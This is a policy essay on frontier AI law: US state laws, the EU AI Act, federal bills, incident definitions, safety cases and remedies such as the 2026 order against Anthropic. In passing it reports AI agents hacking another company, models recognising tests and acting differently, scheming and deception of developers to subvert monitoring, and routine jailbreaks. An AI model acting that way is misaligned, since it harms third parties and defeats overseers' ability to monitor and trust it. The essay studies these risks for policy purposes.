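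| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | Only through the voluntary code |
| Mitigate risk | Describe and follow its own approach | The same | The same | Yes |
| Reach an adequate level of safety | No | No | No | Yes for cybersecurity, arguably for other risks |
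| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a specialist office for filings | Attorney General, with the emergency management agency for filings | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for audits | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

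These laws have been enforced too little to judge how well they work. The Commission has had the power to fine general-purpose model developers for only a few months, and of the three state laws, only California's framework duty is in force. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### Whether any law requires adequate safety

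In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier AI. ARI also said that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years, and that no external standard had stopped them.

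This is right about the three state laws, which all require developers to follow a framework but contain no standard for judging whether it is good enough. A prosecutor might argue that a framework with no real content isn't a "compliant document", but that argument would work only against the worst frameworks.

The claim is too strong if it covers the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, so a developer that followed its own security plan could still be in breach if the plan was poor. The position is less clear for other risks. Article 56, on codes of practice, calls for measures "proportionate to the risks" that take account of their severity and probability. This wording and the Commission's power to demand further mitigations suggest that a token safeguard against a grave danger would not be enough, though a developer might argue that any real reduction in risk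 counts as mitigation.

So the EU probably does have a rather undefined adequacy duty. Its strength depends on how readily the Commission will disagree with a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. If the Commission mostly checks that signatories have followed their own criteria, Article 55 will work much like the state laws in practice. ARI was advising Congress, so it may have had only American law in mind.

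#### ARI's alternative

ARI's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's framework. The standards would cover five areas, including biological and other mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control.

It separates two checks that the Illinois audit could easily blur. Compliance assurance means checking whether a developer follows its framework, and the government could eventually share this work with accredited private firms. Adequacy assurance means checking whether the framework meets the federal standards, and the government would never delegate this work. The division seems sensible because a private auditor can compare conduct with a document, but deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political judgement.

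ARI also wants each round of standards to provide at least as large a safety margin as the last. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a mitigation is adequate, ARI suggests halting development or release until they resolve the dispute. This would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, much as section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act does for employers.

### When a duty turns on a definition

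Incident reporting looks like the easiest of these duties to enforce, because the laws specify who receives the reports and usually set a deadline. Enforcement still depends on what counts as an incident.

California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York uses the same words, as does the engrossed Illinois bill. So a developer might have no duty to report a theft until someone is hurt, when a warning would be least useful. California's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that includes damage to property, so they may protect an employee who deals with such incidents and raises concerns about a theft, even if the developer has no duty to report it.

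Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" listed harms, such as death, serious harm to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether the theft of a model's weights qualifies may depend on whether losing them counts as serious harm to property. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, but a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that the Act itself requires less.

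Such definitions were tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, three of California's four categories of incident probably would not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An unauthorised attack on another company is alarming, but it doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer, so this category may not apply either.

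California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours. The New York period can start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

### The reasonable-care duty that California rejected

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Myrow's radio report that year, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, described the bill as requiring developers to "ensure" that their programs did not lead to such harms. The text asked for reasonable care, which made it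 an endeavour duty rather than the outcome duty that "ensure" suggests.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that the bill would make it very difficult or impossible for developers "to really know what exactly they're supposed to do". This fair notice objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since published frameworks and the EU code has set out what its drafters considered good practice. A court could compare a company's conduct with these, as HSE inspectors compare employers' conduct with relevant good practice.

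Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The vagueness of "reasonable care" was not his main stated objection. A year later he signed SB 53, which moved the idea of care into its findings and kept the written framework as the enforceable part.

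### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of the main frontier AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to WLRN, the original bill would require audits and assessments, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues note that it still sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer with poor practices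 that did not yet pose an imminent risk might therefore face little threat of suspension.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Releasing one without approval would be an obvious breach, but the regulator's test for approval would determine how much safety the bill required.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

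Of the three, MONITOR is closest to current practice. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Companies therefore already face something like a licensing system, but without the notice of the criteria that a statute could give them.

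The Trump administration's formal policy is voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the president that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

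Democrats will control Congress from January, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before the session ends will need to be reintroduced.

#### What would happen to state laws

A federal law could weaken existing duties as well as add to them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand, and neither of the other two proposals would override them.

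An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, had the same problem. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

### Liability bills

Another approach is to make it easier for injured people to sue. Trahan's CLAIM Act would do this for third parties harmed by AI, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act draft has a similar aim. Neither measure requires a regulator to define adequate safety in advance, but developers would still have to guess which precautions would protect them in court.

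A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026, separate from the one Pritzker signed, would do nearly the opposite. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Publishing these documents would therefore protect a developer that was merely careless.

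The framework laws fall between these two. New York's Act and the engrossed Illinois bill give individuals no right to sue over a violation, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. But all three provide that their duties do not limit remedies under other law. That should reduce the risk of the statute blocking other claims, as a statutory enforcement scheme blocked a householder's nuisance claim in *Marcic*. Someone injured by a model could still try an ordinary negligence claim.

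### What developers have proposed

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Companies have expertise that legislators need, but they also stand to gain from rules they already meet. The details vary even among Anthropic's own proposals.

In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

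Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went a good deal further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it included:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies;
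- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successors; and
- mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further.

The last item would be an adequacy duty if someone other than the developer set the thresholds. Critics quoted in the same article thought the outline would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead.

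The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one federal proposal for leaving its most important provision, liability for severe harms, unfinished. The proposal relies on this liability to give its other obligations consequences, but states it only as a principle, so someone would still have to turn it into a standard that a court could apply.

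### The case for requiring only disclosure

People who prefer disclosure laws can accept that frontier AI is dangerous. They might argue that nobody yet knows how to write a good adequacy standard, so a legislature should first find out what developers are doing. SB 53's findings are roughly in line with this view, describing reporting as a way to build evidence, alert the government to emerging risks and avoid burdening smaller companies. Developers could also game tests that were chosen too early, as car makers did with emissions tests.

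Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance group Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so "freezing" a perfect set of rules won't work. He proposes a market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, which would require more than disclosure. His objection applies strongly to detailed safety rules in a statute, but less to a general duty, because what the duty requires can change as good practice improves, without any change in the law.

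Publishing a framework may also help rivals, journalists and employees notice when the company departs from it or quietly weakens it. Once a law makes the framework binding, an executive who wants to ignore it has to overrule the legal department as well as the safety team.

Disclosure also has a political advantage because it demands less of companies. Even so, Utah failed to pass a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but then the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate. A bill with an adequacy duty might well have had less support.

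The argument's main weakness is that it supports disclosure better as a first step than as a permanent arrangement. If the published frameworks show that developers take very different precautions against the same danger, a regulator needs some power to act on what it learns. New York's specialist office must recommend updates to the law in annual reports from 2028, and the legislature could then act on them. Until it does, the office can mostly just ask for more information.

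### The UK, and duties on public bodies

The UK government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had published no bill to do so by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute has tested models by agreement with developers, not under statutory powers.

One general duty in British law, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, could as worded cover an AI developer whose work in Britain exposed the public to physical danger. Using it against a company for what its model did after release would be new, and most frontier models come from companies based outside Britain.

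None of the three American state laws gives a public body a duty to reduce AI risk. Officials have narrower tasks, which they could complete even while the risk grew. California's Department of Technology must review each year whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents. One federal bill, according to WLRN, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology the similarly narrow task of working out how organisations can find and control AI agents.

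The main federal bills rely on powers to block or suspend models. A regulator can decide not to use them, just as a Scottish council can decide not to build a flood defence. ARI's rule that safety margins must never shrink comes closest to a risk-reduction duty on a public body, but it would govern the standards the regulator writes, not the level of risk the public faces.

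## Proving that an AI developer has failed to reduce a risk before harm occurs

A law against catastrophic AI risk has to take effect before a catastrophe. Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, argued that some proposals could never do this. Hernandez, a corporate lawyer turned AI safety researcher, was writing about campaigns to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any task a person can. Some campaigners had defined AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Her main argument goes roughly like this:

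1. A ban on AI that causes human extinction is useful only if it takes effect before extinction.
2. If a ban defines its target by an outcome, it cannot take effect until that outcome has happened.
3. Therefore, a ban that defines AGI by human extinction is useless.

She also thought vagueness would do more damage in an AGI ban than in most areas of law. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic, but society survives. She expected such a ban to resemble a product-safety law backed by fines, and companies to test its limits as multinationals do with tax law. They might get away with most of what the legislature wanted to prevent, and she didn't think a ban that was "80% avoided" would be acceptable.

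Instead, she proposed banning the precursors of a catastrophe. Nuclear agreements rely on measurable thresholds, such as a test explosion of any size, 8 kg of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. An AI law could ban models that can copy themselves without help, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically, although she offered these only as illustrations. Liability would be strict, so a company that built such a model could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

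### Harm and risk as triggers

Premise 2 is true of a duty triggered by harm, such as a duty not to cause a catastrophe, but not of a duty triggered by risk, which a company can breach without hurting anyone. A British jury convicted the pipeline company Exolum over a risk of explosion, though no explosion occurred, and safety inspectors can serve a prohibition notice before an accident.

The definition that Hernandez criticised arguably concerns risk too, because it covers AI that "could" lead to extinction. A regulator could apply it at any time by proving that a model could cause extinction. Proof might be extremely hard to find, but that is a different problem from acting too late.

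Her legal examples are mixed. EU product liability law is strict, but it compensates people whom a defective product has already harmed. The GDPR is a better example because regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. However, the GDPR requires security "appropriate" to the risk, which is a general standard rather than a numerical one. Regulators can therefore enforce a law before harm occurs even if it sets no precise threshold.

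Hernandez's point about vagueness is stronger, but readers of her post raised several good objections, including that most proposals for a ban already use something measurable. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hernandez accepted that her claim was too broad and said she had mainly meant the language campaigners use.

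Another reader pointed out that precise rules can miss their purpose. The former US assault weapons ban listed particular models and features but left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Limits on computing power could fail similarly if better algorithms made the computing power unnecessary. The reader also noted that university researchers had added reasoning skills to an existing model for under $5,000, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model.

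A lawyer in Tokyo questioned whether companies always get away with exploiting vague rules. In his experience, Japan's tax authority deliberately leaves some lines unclear and penalises companies that follow the text of the law but defeat its purpose. It also gives companies some guidance by publishing answers to their questions. Hernandez replied that she worried companies would move dangerous work to countries with laxer enforcement. Companies could also move to escape a precise rule, so her reply supports international enforcement more than precise rules.

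### Evidence about a model that has hurt no one

A regulator that suspects a new model poses an excessive risk could start with capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network.

These tests do not measure risk directly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of a risk. Their own method estimates the risk from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors:

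number of attackers × attempts per attacker each year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success

Risk modellers first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each factor in the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 attackers each make four attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. One expert thinks the model would double the number of attackers and triple their success rate, which raises the damage to $120 million. Another thinks it would only raise the success rate to 3%, which raises the damage to $30 million. Given the same test score, one expert expects the model to add $100 million in damage a year and the other expects $10 million.

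Experts disagreed in this way when the researchers applied the method in the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the variation in quantities grew when the test tasks were harder. Part of the difference may be mathematical, since a probability cannot exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no such limit. There is also little data on real harm from AI to check the estimates against.

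*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 tests, notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes.

#### Passing a test

Evaluations are better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, but when a model fails, the testers may have set it up badly, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this behaviour as a growing problem, along with tests that have become too easy to show differences between models.

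The best public example is Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need both to understand its own circumstances (situational awareness) and to be as stealthy as a top human expert. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

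Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything.

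The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and had limited contact with DeepMind. Their criticisms suggest that passing current tests is weak evidence of safety, though they do not prove that Gemini was dangerous.

#### Safeguards, incidents and documents

A regulator could also test whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed, or "jailbroken", for example to make it help with a cyberattack. But Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that no model has ever avoided being jailbroken. A single jailbreak therefore proves little unless the regulator can also show how easy it is, what it lets people do, and whether they could do the same with a rival's model.

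Incident records may be more persuasive. SeaWorld's reports of whales biting trainers helped the American government prove that a hazard existed, and records of an AI agent evading its controls could serve the same purpose. The absence of incidents is harder to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

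That is reasonable evidence against frequent problems but weak evidence against rare ones. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year would have a better than 99.9% chance of getting through any one month without causing one. A record of public use also cannot help a regulator decide whether to allow a model's release.

A company's own documents might be the most useful evidence. American courts sometimes decide negligence cases with the Hand formula, under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that internal risk assessments can supply the probability and size of the harm, which a court would otherwise have to guess. An email in which an executive rejects a safety team's recommended precaution as too slow would be even more useful,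 because it identifies what the company could have done.

A company can't always defend itself by saying that its rivals did no better. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was held liable for not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs did not have one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save.

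### When experts disagree about the chance

The British test of gross disproportion requires an estimate of the risk. Inspectors can often estimate the risk from an unguarded machine using past accidents, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

Suppose a precaution would remove the chance of an accident that kills one million people. If preventing each death is worth £2 million, preventing the accident is worth £2 trillion. The precaution is therefore worth £2 trillion multiplied by the chance it removes. The last column uses a disproportion factor of 10.

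| Chance removed | Value of the precaution | Most a company might have to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £2 million | £20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £200 million | £2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | £20 billion | £200 billion |

Now suppose the precaution is a six-month delay that costs the developer £1 billion. If the chance is 1 in a million, the delay costs 500 times what it is worth, and the company can refuse. If the chance is 1 in 100, the delay costs a twentieth of what it is worth, and refusing would be indefensible. With a factor of 10, the developer must delay if the chance is above 1 in 20,000. The choice of factor mattered most for the machine guard, but here raising it from 1 to 10 changes the spending limit tenfold, while the experts' disagreement changes it 10,000-fold.

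Averaging the estimates does not help much, because the result depends on the type of average and there is no obvious legal reason to choose one over the other. The ordinary average of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million is about 1 in 200, which is nearly all due to the more worried expert. The precaution would then be worth about £10 billion. The geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times lower than one estimate and 100 times higher than the other. The precaution would then be worth £200 million, and the company's duty would depend on whether a cost of five times the benefit was grossly disproportionate.

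Differences this large are realistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent figures' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. In a 2023 survey, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. These estimates concern AI in general. A court would need an estimate of how much one precaution would reduce the risk from one model, which is probably harder to produce.

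A similar problem arose when opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claimed that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) examines how an American court might decide whether to stop the machine temporarily. Multiplying probability by harm would favour almost anyone who could imagine a terrible enough accident, because harm that great "tends to swamp even tremendous probability discounting". But a judge who dismissed the claim as silly would have to understand the physics well enough to be sure, possibly at a hearing only ten days after the case began.

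### A risk limit, a reverse burden or a safety case

A legislature can change what the experts have to argue about and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, even though it can't make them agree.

| Rule | Main question | Who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Cost test, with the burden on the regulator | Was a further precaution worth its cost? | Developer |
| Fixed limit, with the burden on the regulator | Is the risk above the limit? | Developer |
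| Cost test, with the burden on the developer | Had the developer taken every precaution worth its cost? | Regulator |
| Safety case required before release | Has the developer justified its claim that the model is safe enough? | Probably the regulator |

#### Fixed limits

A fixed limit on risk removes the argument about cost. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can support a claim that a plane meets this limit by testing parts repeatedly and studying how planes have failed before.

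No one can yet test an AI model for catastrophe in this way. If the limit were a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, an expert who estimated the chance at 1 in a million would say the model passed, and one who estimated it at 1 in 100 would say it failed. The limit would not resolve their disagreement, but a company could no longer argue that safety was too expensive.

A limit would also make the level of acceptable risk a public decision. At present, developers mostly set that level themselves, often without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 0% for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

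#### Reversing the burden

Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act makes employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from winning a case merely because nobody understood its model.

One reader of Hernandez's post proposed a much stronger version that would treat every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable of being dangerous. Another replied that a similar definition of a nuclear weapon could cover a glass of tap water. The first reader answered that physicists can work out how much uranium is dangerous without causing an explosion, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

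Both have a point, and the fairness of a reverse burden depends on what the developer has to prove. A company could plausibly show that it had run the recognised tests, considered the available safeguards and adopted every one that was reasonably practicable. It probably could not prove that a very capable model would never cause a catastrophe. A law that demanded such proof would in effect be a ban, and the legislature should probably say so.

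#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the technique began formally in the UK and has spread to industries including healthcare and high-rise building. The operator has to keep the case up to date for as long as the system exists.

If a developer needs an adequate safety case before it can release a model, the regulator only has to find a serious gap in the argument, not prove that the model is dangerous. For example, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This would be poor evidence in a prosecution, because an unproven claim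 may still be true, but it might be enough for a regulator to refuse approval until Anthropic improved its case.

When METR reviewed sabotage risk, it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. A legislature would have to say whether the regulator may approve a model in such a case. Approving it would weaken the rule, but refusing would delay a model that METR thought was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

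A regulator also needs to know exactly what the developer is claiming. DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so its reviewers had to choose a definition. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also identified weaknesses in its own argument but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. Six reviewers needed about four person-months for a single round of comments. Many regulators would struggle to find people with the right skills, and developers under commercial pressure would want a much faster answer.

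*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage. They also risk becoming mere paperwork. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worried that developers would use AI to write convincing safety cases that no human decision-maker properly understood. They suggested testing whether the person responsible could explain the argument, predict how the system would behave and say what would change the decision. They had not yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

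Kierans and colleagues draw a similar warning from Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. Requiring a safety case would not prevent this unless the regulator also looked for dangers the developer had left out.

### Knowledge and control

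All these rules assume that a company can find out what its AI might do and prevent the worst outcomes. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. An AI agent receives a goal from its user but chooses its own methods, which may include recruiting other AI systems. Its users may be unable to predict what it will do or get a reliable explanation afterwards.

Responsibility is also hard to assign because several companies contribute to one system. A developer knows more about a model's flaws, while a bank that uses the model knows more about the loans it will assess. Another company may have adapted the model before the bank used it. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who think responsibility makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control. By that standard, it may be unfair to hold the bank responsible for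 a flaw that the developer never disclosed.

The argument is weaker when the accused is a frontier developer. The developer might not foresee a particular disaster, but it knows that it can't fully predict how its system will behave, and it decides whether to release it. Exolum's managers did not know how large the leak was when digging began, and the Court of Appeal treated that uncertainty as part of the danger. A court could take the same view of a developer that released a powerful agent without knowing whether its safeguards would work. The developer would be harder to blame if a customer had removed those safeguards.

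Companies already have a reason to avoid monitoring themselves too closely, and Reed and colleagues point out that the evidence from monitoring can matter under several laws at once. If a bank monitors its lending system to satisfy a financial regulator and finds bias, that finding could help prove breaches of financial rules, the GDPR and the AI Act.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about records. They cite nuclear industry research, based partly on discussions with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good documentation can significantly reduce an operator's liability. The two views are compatible, because records help a company that fixes the problems it finds and harm one that doesn't. The law can increase this difference by requiring companies to monitor their systems, penalising missing records, and treating prompt correction more leniently than inaction.

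For open-ended duties such as reasonable care, Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach by comparing automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. The human comparison works less well for catastrophic risk, because no human worker can talk to millions of people at once or make copies of themselves. An AI agent could make fewer mistakes than a person on each task and still create a much larger danger overall.

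### Remedies that work before harm

A fine would mean very little after an accident that killed a million people. Almost no company could pay for the £2 trillion of damage in the earlier example, and the money would not bring anyone back. The damage from a nuclear accident could also exceed what an American operator would have to pay. Kierans and colleagues explain that American law caps the operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry.

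Fines can still be useful before an accident, such as when a developer refuses to run a test or conceals the results. Hernandez's concern about companies treating fines as a business cost applies here too, so the fine would have to exceed what the company gained by breaking the rule. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also makes a good case for keeping liability after harm, because some dangers emerge only when people use a system in the real world. Liability can work for harms a company can pay for, but it cannot replace prevention where the first accident might be catastrophic.

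For the largest risks, an order to stop or withhold a model matters more than a fine. Reed and colleagues would give supervisors real-time access to an AI system's logs and possibly the authority to suspend the system. They also note that the AI Act already requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to consider that a risk may exist. This duty resembles a safety inspector's prohibition notice, except that the organisation must act without waiting for a regulator.

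#### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government got two AI models withdrawn before any reported catastrophe. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which it had released to the public that week, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a possible jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*, so it switched off both models for everyone.

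The order was quick, but it was a poor model for a statutory power. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and did not receive detailed reasons beforehand. Agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier. The order did not cover OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable capabilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said it was widely agreed that developers could not fully fix jailbreaks.

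Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in criticising the order, but the lack of stated reasons is still a problem. A developer that doesn't know what the regulator objects to can't fix it, and a court can't easily tell whether the regulator acted on evidence or on a political grudge. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the government at the time.

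A better law would specify what evidence the regulator needs to order a model offline, require written reasons for the order and allow a fast appeal. The model could stay offline during the appeal, as a dangerous machine normally does after a prohibition notice. This would sometimes keep a safe model offline, so the law should also require the regulator to review the order as soon as new evidence arrives.

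#### Partial releases and internal use

A regulator can allow a partial release. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that, two weeks after the original order, the government also approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. A staged release gives testers more time and reduces the harm from a mistaken restriction, but it also lets officials decide which businesses get the best models first.

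Timing matters most when a release is hard to reverse. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran the model on computers it controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can keep copies, and a later recall order won't retrieve them.

Withholding release also does not reduce the danger from a model that a company uses internally. Kierans and colleagues cite concerns that developers may use their most advanced systems privately for long periods to speed up their own research, with less and less human oversight. To stop this, a regulator would need to know about the model and have the power to restrict training and internal use.

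## Proposed duties of cooperation among AI developers

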